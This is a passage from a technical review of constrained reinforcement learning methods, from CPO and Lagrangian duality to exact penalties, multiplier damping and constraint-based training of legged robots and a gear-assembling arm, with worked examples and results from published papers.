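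so ν does the same job as a Lagrange multiplier. But CPO calculates ν afresh from each batch and keeps nothing from earlier updates. If no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost within the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest.

In theory, CPO bounds how far any new policy can exceed the budget. The bound relies on accurate estimates, but a real update has a noisy batch, an imperfect critic and a nonlinear cost function. Ray and colleagues infer that such approximation errors caused the violations, and that their tasks were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO, but they did not measure the errors separately.

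One likely reason that the errors hurt CPO more than PPO-Lagrangian is that CPO doesn't use past errors to adjust later updates. If the approximation always predicts a cost 10 below the true value, a step meant to bring the cost to the limit of 25 brings it to 35 instead. The next update repeats the error, and the cost is 35 again. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty multiplier using the measured cost rather than a prediction. The multiplier keeps growing as long as the measured cost is above 25, so a constant excess cannot persist.

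CPO did better in later experiments. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) ran it on eight tasks with the same limit of 25. Its final costs were between 16 and 34, while unconstrained PPO's were between 43 and 976. These tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2019. Still, CPO's poor results in 2019 may be partly due to its implementation. Ray and colleagues had left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any algorithm at its best.

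### The zero-duality-gap theorem

A multiplier can solve a constrained problem only if some value of it leads to the right trade-off. To check this, mathematicians use the dual function, the highest score that any policy can achieve at a given multiplier:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big].$$

For the two routes, this is

$$D(\lambda) = \max(10 - 0.05\lambda,\ 8) + 0.02\lambda .$$

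*D* is never lower than the best return within the budget, because the second term never reduces the value of a policy within the budget. In the example, *D* falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 8.8 at λ = 40 and then rises. Its lowest value equals the best return within the budget, so the duality gap, the difference between the two, is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every budget. If the gap were larger than zero, as it is in many optimisation problems, no multiplier would give the right answer. Reinforcement learning had seemed likely to have such a gap because return is not a concave function of the policy.

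The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies, there is a third that visits every combination of state and action at a weighted average of their rates, so its return and cost are weighted averages too. The graph of the best return against the budget is therefore concave, which means that each point on it can be matched by a multiplier. For the two routes, the graph is the straight line 8 + 40*b* for collision budgets *b* up to 5 per cent. Its slope of 40 equals the best multiplier, which therefore measures how much the average reward would rise if the budget were relaxed. At that budget, allowing one more collision per hundred trips would add 0.4.

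Neural networks cannot represent every possible policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is small if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the two policies' visiting rates differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the error can grow a hundredfold, so the network must be accurate to keep the gap small.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the solution. Computing *D* at a single multiplier requires the best possible policy for that multiplier, which PPO is not guaranteed to find. Even the right multiplier may not identify the right policy, as the tie at 40 shows.

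*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) examines this second problem with a patrolling robot. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them, which it has to cross to get from one to the other. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task, but no fixed set of reward weights reliably produces this policy. If one region is worth more than everything else, the robot stays there. If the middle is worth most, the robot spends half its time there, which leaves too little time to meet the requirements for both regions. The right policy is optimal only when the weights are equal, and every other policy then earns the same reward.

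Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that if the multiplier keeps changing and the policy is always the best one for its current value, the behaviour over time meets the constraints. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most η*B*²/2, where *B* is the largest possible distance between cost and budget. If a route's cost is its collision probability, *B* is 0.03 in the two-route cycle, so the shortfall can be at most 0.09, though the cycle in the table has no shortfall. However, if the updates are stopped at some point, the current policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

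One proposal is to give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after training. The deployed robot would then switch between behaviours and meet its requirements over time. This suits patrolling, but with a collision budget the robot would have to collide with things during deployment before it became more careful.

### Penalties on the excess

The fixed penalty in the two-route example applies to every collision. A different kind applies only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

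$$J(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this form together with a PPO-style loss. If *p* is the share of trips on the short route, the two-route objective becomes 8 + 2*p* − κ max(0, 0.05*p* − 0.02). With κ = 100 it gives these scores:

| Share of trips on the short route | Reward | Penalty | Total |
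|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

At any κ above 40, the best policy is the one the designer wanted. A fixed number can therefore select the right mixture, provided that it multiplies only the cost above the limit and not the whole cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove that such a penalty is exact for problems with a concave objective and a convex constraint, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is larger than the optimal multiplier.

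The designer still has to choose κ without knowing the optimal multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that setting it very high to be safe can amplify errors in the gradient. For example, if a route's true collision rate is 2 per cent, an estimate from a batch of 100 trips has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With κ = 1,000, an overestimate of that size lowers the objective by 14, which is seven times the difference in reward between the two routes.

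A fixed penalty is enough, in principle, for failures that should never happen. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that when a robot can avoid failure entirely, some finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the task, and any larger penalty does too. In the two-route example with a budget of zero, the robot takes the long route whether the penalty is 41 or 4,000.

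The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the robot's dynamics, and engineers often cannot compute it. Discounting can make it very large. Suppose a reckless gait earns 1 more per step than a careful one but ends in a fall after ten seconds, at fifty steps per second. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward is worth about 99 at the start, while a penalty 500 steps away is discounted to 0.66 per cent of its value. Ignoring any reward lost after the fall, the penalty would have to exceed 15,000 to make the careful gait better. A penalty that large doesn't change which policy is best, but it can stop PPO from finding it, as happened with the robots that avoided the button they were supposed to press.

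### Damping the multiplier

In the two-route cycle the policy jumps from one route to the other. A PPO policy changes gradually, and it can still oscillate. Let *p* again be the share of short trips. Training raises *p* while λ is below 40 and lowers it while λ is above 40. The multiplier in turn rises while *p* is above 0.4 and falls while it is below:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k_1\,(2 - 0.05\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = k_2\,(0.05p - 0.02).$$

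When the multiplier λ passes 40, *p* starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until *p* reaches the target of 0.4. By then λ is well above 40, so it pushes *p* far below the target. Then the same thing happens in reverse. The equations are the same as those for a weight on a frictionless spring, so the swings never die out.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) adjust the penalty with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is the integral part, a running total of past excesses over the cost limit. Their method adds a proportional part, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative part, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. When the cost begins to fall, the proportional part shrinks, so the total penalty eases before the cost overshoots. This damps the oscillations, but engineers have to tune three gains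 instead of one step size.

CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), which Belouadah and colleagues presented in 2026, also reacts to the current excess, but only above the budget. It strengthens the multiplier to

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ C-d)}{\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2},$$

where ∇*C* is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters and α is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the squared gradient adjusts the correction to how sensitive the cost is. If a small change in the parameters has a large effect on the cost, a strong correction would overshoot, so CSPO makes a weaker one. Where the cost barely responds, it pushes harder. Taken alone, the added term would lead to a step that removes a fraction α of the excess, if the cost were a straight line. Inside the budget the term is zero, so the best constrained policy stays the same.

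### Measuring recovery

Belouadah and colleagues also proposed three measures for policies that exceed their cost limit. Time to safety is the number of training epochs until the average cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit, counted after the first 30 per cent of training.

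The experiments used nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. In four of the tasks, the robot navigates around unsafe areas. In the other five, which include Ant and Hopper, it has to move forward without going too fast. The table gives the time to safety in epochs of 20,000 steps. APPO is an augmented-Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
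|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, and APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Reward preservation was close to 1 for most algorithms on most tasks, so it barely distinguishes them.

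On Ant, CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but spent about the same total time above the limit, with 123 violations per run compared with 122. These must be counts of epochs, because 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would not fit into a 500-epoch run. CSPO's time above the limit was therefore split into more, shorter periods. On Hopper, CSPO spent much less time above the limit, 13 epochs compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

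None of the three measures includes the size of a violation, so an average cost of 26 counts the same as one of 200. A policy whose cost averages exactly 25, the limit, will also exceed it in roughly half its epochs by chance. A low violation frequency therefore partly reflects how far below the limit an algorithm keeps its cost. On Hopper, for example, CSPO's final cost was only 7.

At the end of training, CSPO's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian was mostly small. Its return was 3,232 compared with 3,134 on Ant, at nearly the same cost, and 23.8 compared with 21.8 on PointGoal. The exception was Hopper, where CSPO's return was 1,692 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 607. On HalfCheetah, several older methods, including PID, stayed within the cost limit and had far higher returns than CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. An automatic rule for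 α controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

### Approaching the limit slowly

The methods described so far correct a policy after it has reached or passed the limit. Milosevic and colleagues argue that the approach to the limit also matters, because a policy that reaches it early in training may get stuck with mediocre behaviour that is just safe enough. Their method, central-path PPO (C3PO), slows that approach.

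At each update, C3PO penalises any predicted increase in cost beyond a small fraction *w* of the remaining budget. The C3PO paper uses *w* = 0.05. If the current cost is 5 and the limit is 25, the next policy may add 1 without a penalty. If the cost then reaches 6, the following update may add 0.95. The allowance shrinks as the cost approaches the limit, so using half of the remaining budget without a penalty takes at least 14 updates. The method becomes P3O when the cost is above the limit or when *w* = 1.

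Their experiments make the comparison that was missing in 2019, between an adaptive multiplier and a fixed exact penalty. The table gives the return on five of the eight tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,402 (887) | 3,210 (29) | 3,122 (21) | 3,106 (25) | 3,043 (15) |
| HalfCheetah | 6,583 (976) | 3,033 (23) | 3,020 (27) | 2,824 (23) | 2,458 (13) |
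| Hopper | 1,810 (435) | 240 (39) | 1,633 (15) | 1,696 (26) | 1,674 (10) |
| PointGoal | 26.6 (51) | 9.4 (23) | 5.7 (17) | 20.4 (28) | 23.8 (38) |
| CarButton | 18.2 (378) | 0.3 (39) | 0.2 (41) | 1.1 (34) | 2.3 (53) |

The fixed exact penalty did about as well as the adaptive multiplier on Ant and HalfCheetah, and much better on Hopper. Both were safe on PointGoal but slow to collect goals. C3PO left much of the budget unused in the locomotion tasks and gave up some return on HalfCheetah, but its cost was well above the limit on PointGoal and CarButton. All five algorithms in the table failed on CarButton. The PID method stayed within the limit there, with a cost of 24, but its return was negative.

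The two recent papers report different returns for PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal, Milosevic and colleagues report a return of 9.4 and Belouadah and colleagues report 21.8, both with a cost of about 22. On HalfCheetah, Milosevic and colleagues report the higher return, 3,033 compared with 1,841. Both teams used 10 million training steps, five seeds and the same limit. A difference between the tasks themselves is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two teams' PointGoal results for the PID method are close (6.1 and 6.4).

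PPO-Lagrangian's settings are a more likely explanation for the gap between the two papers' results. Belouadah and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. A high starting value often made the policy too cautious, and a low one could lead to long violations. With an adaptive multiplier, designers don't have to choose the penalty, but they still have to tune how the multiplier adapts. On PointGoal, the gap between the two papers' results for PPO-Lagrangian is six times as large as CSPO's lead over it.

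## Legged robots trained with constraints instead of tuned penalties

Safety Gym has a single cost, and the researchers chose its limit of 25. A walking robot has many limits, and engineers know some of them in advance because a motor's specifications include its maximum torque and speed. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used such limits to replace most of the reward terms in a walking controller. They mainly wanted to save engineering work, since tuning a reward with ten or more terms often takes several months.

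The reward keeps three terms, which penalise velocity errors, torque and abrupt changes in the joint targets. Eleven constraints cover the other requirements, from joint limits to step rhythm.

### Limits on probabilities and on averages

Six of the constraints limit how often something happens. The cost of body contact, for example, is 1 at each step when a part other than a foot touches something, so the limit of 0.025 allows contact in 2.5 per cent of steps. Kim and colleagues would have preferred a limit of zero, but a policy that chooses its actions at random can hardly meet it.

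The other five constraints limit the average of a measured quantity. One limits the average speed at which a foot slides on the ground, to 0.2 m/s for the quadrupeds. Some slipping is unavoidable on a slick surface, so limiting the average is more suitable than banning slipping. Every limit is an upper limit, so to make the robot lift its feet at least 7 cm, the engineer negates the foot height and sets the limit to −0.07 m.

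The training program can read the allowed joint positions, speeds and torques from the file that describes the robot, but the designer must still choose how often a joint may leave its range. Each of the twelve joints adds one twelfth to the cost when it is out of range, so a limit of 0.025 on the average cost would let one joint exceed its maximum torque 30 per cent of the time if the other eleven never did.

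### A barrier inside the policy update

To enforce the limits, Kim and colleagues adapted interior-point policy optimisation, which *IPO* (2019) introduced as an addition to PPO's clipped objective. The method maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_c^{(k)}(\pi)\big),$$

where *d*ₖ is the limit converted to a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.025 per step becomes 2.5. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, which creates a barrier that a policy inside the limits cannot profitably cross.

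Differentiating the logarithm shows that the barrier acts as a penalty on the cost with weight

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{t\,\big(d_k - J_c^{(k)}\big)}.$$

Kim and colleagues used *t* = 100, which gives a weight of 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 0.1 when it is 0.1 below. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight depends only on how far the cost currently is below the limit. A larger *t* approximates a hard limit more closely, but Belouadah and colleagues note that it also makes the gradient steeper near the boundary.

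The logarithm has no value once the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot exceeds most of its limits. Kim's team therefore raised the limit temporarily at each update:

$$d_k^{\text{now}} = \max\big(d_k,\ J_c^{(k)} + \alpha d_k\big),\qquad \alpha = 0.02 .$$

If the cost is 10 and the true limit is 2.5, the temporary limit is 10.05. The update starts with the cost 0.05 below the temporary limit, which makes the penalty weight 0.2. The weight stays at 0.2 until the cost is within the true limit, so a violated constraint works much like a fixed penalty.

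When the researchers raised either *t* or α tenfold, the penalty became ten times weaker, so unwanted body motion ended at 0.45 or 0.44 m/s, above its limit of 0.35 m/s. Making *t* ten times smaller strengthened the penalty, so the robot stayed far inside its limits but followed velocity commands less well.

Kim and colleagues used TRPO as the optimiser. TRPO tests each proposed step on the batch and shortens it if necessary, so the program can check the constraints during that test. They also tried PPO and found it easier to implement but less stable.

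### Nine tuning rounds or three

To show how constraints save work, Kim and colleagues started with a simulated quadruped that was rewarded only for moving forward faster than 1 m/s with little torque. It moved fast enough, but its body and shanks often hit things, its feet slipped, and it did not trot. The researchers then corrected these faults one at a time, once with penalties and once with constraints.

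| Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| **Penalties** | | | | |
| 1. Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2. Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3. Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4. Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5. Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
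| 6. Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7. Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8. Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9. Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| **Constraints** | | | | |
| 1. Contact limit 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 2. Slip limit 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3. Gait limit 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

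The difference between nine rounds and three depends heavily on the first guesses. An engineer who had started every penalty weight at 10,000 would have needed only four of the nine rounds. The last rows are better evidence for constraints. Adding the gait penalty increased foot slip from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s, because the policy can trade one penalty against the other when both are in the same sum. Adding the gait constraint also increased slip, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but slip stayed within its limit. Each row gives a single figure with no spread between seeds, so small differences may be noise.

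### Seven simulated robots and two real ones

Kim and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for six quadrupeds and the two-legged Atlas, robots with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one for torque, but they also changed several constraints. Small robots had to lift their feet 5 cm instead of 7, and they allowed Atlas more foot slip because its feet are modelled as boxes. They set Atlas's hip range by hand after watching online videos of the robot.

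The researchers compared the constrained version with a conventional reward of twelve terms, tuned for their own quadruped, Raibo. When they used the same reward settings to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, it followed commands poorly and held its legs at odd angles. The constrained version transferred well. On Raibo, however, the conventional reward gave a smaller velocity error, 0.36 compared with 0.50. The constrained version reached 0.37 only after the researchers changed the formula of the tracking reward and chose new weights, so it still needed reward tuning.

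For tests on real robots, the team trained a second policy to imitate the first using only the robot's own sensors, without cameras. Raibo and Mini-cheetah walked on slippery hills, stairs, soft ground, loose planks, a moving cart and leaves that hid obstacles. Raibo also ran at 2 m/s on grass and climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s.

In about 25 minutes of outdoor data, Raibo's costs were 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below 0.025. This is unusually direct evidence that limits learned in simulation can hold on a real robot. It covers only these three constraints because Raibo's sensors cannot directly measure the others. Strain on a single joint may also not show in the averages. If one joint caused all the torque violations, it was over its limit for 36 seconds.

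### Putting costs and rewards on one scale

*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) compares five constrained algorithms on a simulated ANYmal C. The robot had to walk on flat ground without moving any joint faster than 6 rad/s. A revised version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

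The table shows the best result for each algorithm and how many settings Lee's team tried. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty on excess cost, appears with and without normalised costs. CRPO improves the reward when costs are within the limit and reduces the cost when they exceed it. FOCOPS works out an ideal constrained policy, then fits the network to it.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
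|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| P3O, normalised | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Barrier (IPO), normalised | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

Normalisation deals with a mismatch in scale. Each update weighs the advantage for reward against the corresponding advantage for cost. If violations are rare, the cost advantages may vary by only 0.01 while the reward advantages vary by 1. A penalty weight of 1 then has almost no effect, and it weakens further as the robot improves. Lee and colleagues subtract the batch mean μ from the cost advantages and divide by their standard deviation σ. They convert the limit in the same way, so that the constraint becomes

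$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_c-\mu}{\sigma}\right] + \frac{(1-\gamma)(J_c-d)+\mu}{\sigma} \le 0 .$$

Without normalisation, P3O had 62 violations per episode at a penalty weight of 1, and the researchers had to raise the weight to 120 to reduce this to 0.96 violations. With normalisation, a weight of 1 gave 0.49 violations on the first attempt. This is convincing evidence that normalisation reduces tuning, but the ranking of the leading algorithms is unconvincing because their violation counts varied more between runs than between algorithms.

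PPO-Lagrangian barely learned to walk at two of its five settings, both of which started with higher multipliers than the three that worked. With a budget of zero, the multiplier rises with every violation and nothing lowers it, which makes the problem worse.

The definition of the cost also affects the number and size of violations. With normalised P3O, the robot had 0.53 violations per episode when every violation counted equally and 2.77 when the cost was the square of the excess speed, but the latter were smaller on average. The squared cost is therefore the better choice for an engineer who worries about one large overshoot.

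Lee and colleagues compared normalised P3O with PPO trained on penalties for the same limits, using a physical quadruped with wheels on its feet. They set the limits at about three quarters of what the motors can take. At a 20 cm drop, the constrained policy slowed down while the PPO policy sped up. The constrained policy still exceeded the joint-speed limit in two short peaks, but the margin between that limit and the motors' capacity made them less dangerous. The evidence is thin because it consists mostly of plotted runs comparing the constrained policy with PPO under one set of penalty weights.

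### Violations that shrink the future reward

Chane-Sane, Léziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, use PPO without extra critics or multipliers. A fall in the ANYmal set-up cost the robot all its later reward. CaT makes this loss partial. If *v*ᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint *i*, the probability of termination is

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right),$$

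where *v*ᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent violation and *p*ᵢ is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. Training multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps walking, so it can learn to recover.

Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 Nm produces 4 Nm, the largest recent excess is 5 Nm, and *p*ᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.05, which reduces an expected future reward of 100 units by 5. Later in training, when the largest excess has fallen to 1 Nm, the same violation reduces it by 25, so the method becomes stricter as the robot improves. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the worst violation counts at any moment.

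CaT needs rewards that are never negative. If future rewards were negative, losing them would increase the total reward, as it did for the Unitree robot that could stop accumulating negative rewards by falling.

Chane-Sane's team trained Solo-12, a light quadruped, with more than 60 constraints. They made collisions and heavy footfalls "hard" constraints, with *p*ᵢ = 1. For the rest, they raised *p*ᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they made every constraint hard, the policy earned zero reward. An untrained robot violates some constraint at almost every step, so it loses all its future reward and no action looks better than another.

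On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 per cent for normalised P3O. The P3O figures come from the CaT paper's own reproduction of the method, which learned only after two of its constraints were turned into rewards.

On the physical robot, they made 160 attempts per version at stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform:

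| Version | Success | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first two versions applied the style constraints, such as a level body, only on flat ground. Climbing a platform requires the robot to tilt, so enforcing a level body everywhere made the task much harder. The version with velocity as a reward often did not attempt to climb stairs sideways, which may partly explain its low torque. Laboratory cameras tracked the robot and supplied its terrain map, so these tests provide little evidence of how it would cope with errors in its own sensing.

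Later work has used CaT on other robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains the two-legged robot Bolt with CaT and PPO in simulation, then transfers the policy to hardware.

### Learning on a 60 kg robot

All these policies learned in simulation, where violations do no damage. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a physical Unitree B1 from scratch. Their method, ROGER, lowers the weight of the task reward and raises the weights of the penalties as the robot nears a limit. For estimated penalties *R*ⱼ with limits τⱼ, it computes

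$$\Delta = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j (R_j/\tau_j)^2\Big),$$

then gives the task reward a weight of 1 − Δ and divides Δ among the penalties in proportion to their terms in the sum. The estimates include a margin of three standard deviations to allow for exploration.

Training penalized the B1 for roll and pitch, each with a limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). If the estimates are 0.08 for roll and 0.06 for pitch, Δ is (0.08/0.2)² + (0.06/0.2)² = 0.25, and the reward weight is three times the combined penalty weight. If roll doubles to 0.16, Δ rises to 0.73 and the ratio drops from 3 to less than 0.4. At the limit, the robot learns only from the penalties. ROGER sets a strong penalty immediately, whereas PPO-Lagrangian needs several updates to build one up.

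ROGER sets only the weights, so it needs a separate optimiser. On the B1, the researchers used SME-AGOL instead of PPO. PPO adds fresh noise to every action, whereas SME-AGOL changes the network's parameters slightly at the start of each episode, which keeps the trial movements smooth. Its update resembles a policy gradient, with noise on the parameters instead of the joint targets. The network also has a built-in rhythm, and the researchers locked the joints that move the legs sideways.

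The robot completed five training runs of almost an hour each without falling. It reached 0.1 m/s after about 10 minutes and 0.3 m/s after about 40, while roll and pitch stayed within their limits. It dragged a wheeled frame with slack ropes that would have caught it if it fell. This is a notable result for a robot of that weight, but with only five runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.

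It is also unclear how much of the success comes from ROGER. In simulation, the same controller without penalties tilted by more than 30 degrees, so it was not safe by itself. A carefully tuned fixed penalty was nearly as safe as ROGER, with three violations in 25,000 steps compared with one in 50,000. ROGER had a clearer advantage in speed, at 0.6 m/s compared with about 0.3 m/s.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong used PPO only in simulation, including on a one-legged hopper. With ROGER, the hopper travelled 20 per cent farther and used 57 per cent less torque than with the default reward, but it could still fall. They say ROGER works best when a small change in behaviour cannot suddenly tip the robot over.

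### Choosing limits instead of weights

A torque limit is easier to choose than a torque weight, because an engineer can look it up and it means the same on every robot. Many of the other limits are less obvious. Kim's team chose the limits for foot slip and unwanted body motion after looking at training logs. They set the gait limit at 0.025 in the trotting example and at a looser 0.25 for the rough-terrain controllers. Some methods also keep weights. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which uses normalised P3O, has a threshold and a penalty weight for every cost.

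Limits can also conflict. A robot trained with penalties compromises between demands it cannot both satisfy, but a set of constraints may have no solution. Kim's temporary limits keep each update feasible but do not make the final set feasible. Even when good policies exist, training may not reach them, as happened with Solo-12 when every constraint was hard. Lee and colleagues found that enforcing constraints made training settle too early, so they started with a low penalty weight and raised it slowly. *ECO* (2026) still describes the choice of constraints and optimiser for humanoids as a critical challenge.

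*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues that CaT gives no signal until a limit is broken and that a logarithmic barrier grows without bound near the limit. It instead uses a bounded penalty that starts shortly before the limit. Fixes like this tend to add settings, and in this case someone has to choose where the penalty starts.

The comparisons between methods also deserve caution. Kim and colleagues found their barrier better than P3O, Lee and colleagues preferred their normalised P3O to a barrier, and Chane-Sane and colleagues found CaT better than normalised P3O. The robots and tasks differed, and each team knew its own method best. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) repeats the claim that constraints are easier to tune, citing Kim's and Lee's teams. It adds that earlier work on CaT had not examined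 how terminations interact with reward design.

None of these experiments measured how long engineers outside the research team needed to produce a good controller. A study like Booth's, with half the experts designing penalties and the other half designing constraints, would test the claim much better than a tuning log written by the researchers who developed one of the methods.

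## A force limit in gear assembly, from simulation to hardware

Limits on torque and joint speed protect the robot itself. An arm that fits parts together also needs a limit on contact force, because pressing too hard can damage the parts or make them slip in the gripper. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a gear onto a shaft while limiting how often the contact force exceeded 15 N. They then ran the policy on a physical robot without further training. They also repeated a simulated quadruped task with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how reliably the algorithm meets its limits.

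### The augmented Lagrangian

PPO-EAL adds one term to the PPO-Lagrangian objective. With a single cost, it maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big)^2 .$$

The last term squares the excess cost and is zero within the limit. Above the limit, the total penalty weight on cost is λ + β(*J*_c − *d*), which increases as soon as the cost rises, before the multiplier has adjusted. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this immediate response as one reason such a term reduces oscillation.

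A quadratic penalty alone never quite enforces a limit, because its slope is zero at the limit. In the delivery-robot example, the best multiplier is 40 and the budget allows collisions on 2 per cent of trips. With a multiplier λ below 40 and a large enough penalty factor β, the best policy exceeds the budget by (40 − λ)/β. If λ is 0, the robot collides on 3 per cent of trips when β is 4,000 and on 2.1 per cent when β is 40,000, and only an infinite β would remove the excess. If λ is 40, there is no excess at any positive β, so a finite β can be enough when there is a multiplier. In more complex problems, β must also exceed some minimum so that the objective curves downwards in every direction around the best policy.

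*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that P3O's linear penalty is exact at a finite penalty factor. Ding and colleagues write that penalty methods such as P3O need very large or infinite factors, which is true of quadratic penalties but not of P3O's. PPO-EAL's advantage over P3O would be that nobody has to guess the penalty factor in advance.

The theorem behind PPO-EAL also has a gap. Its proof concerns the textbook augmented Lagrangian, which Belouadah and colleagues describe in their account of APPO. There the quadratic term starts to act while the cost is still λ/β below the limit. In PPO-EAL's objective it starts only at the limit. For the two delivery routes, with λ = 40 and β = 4,000, the objectives give these scores:

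| Share of trips on the short route | Collision rate | Multiplier alone | PPO-EAL | Textbook version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 1% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 2% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8.8 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 5% | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

PPO-EAL's extra term rules out policies above the limit, but only the textbook version singles out the 40 per cent mixture. The 20 per cent mixture is within the budget, and no small change improves its PPO-EAL score. It would therefore count as a solution under the theorem, although it earns 0.4 less reward than the best policy. Training should still move the policy away from this mixture, because the multiplier falls while the cost is below the budget, and taking the short route more often then improves the score again.

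### Damping and the printed update rule

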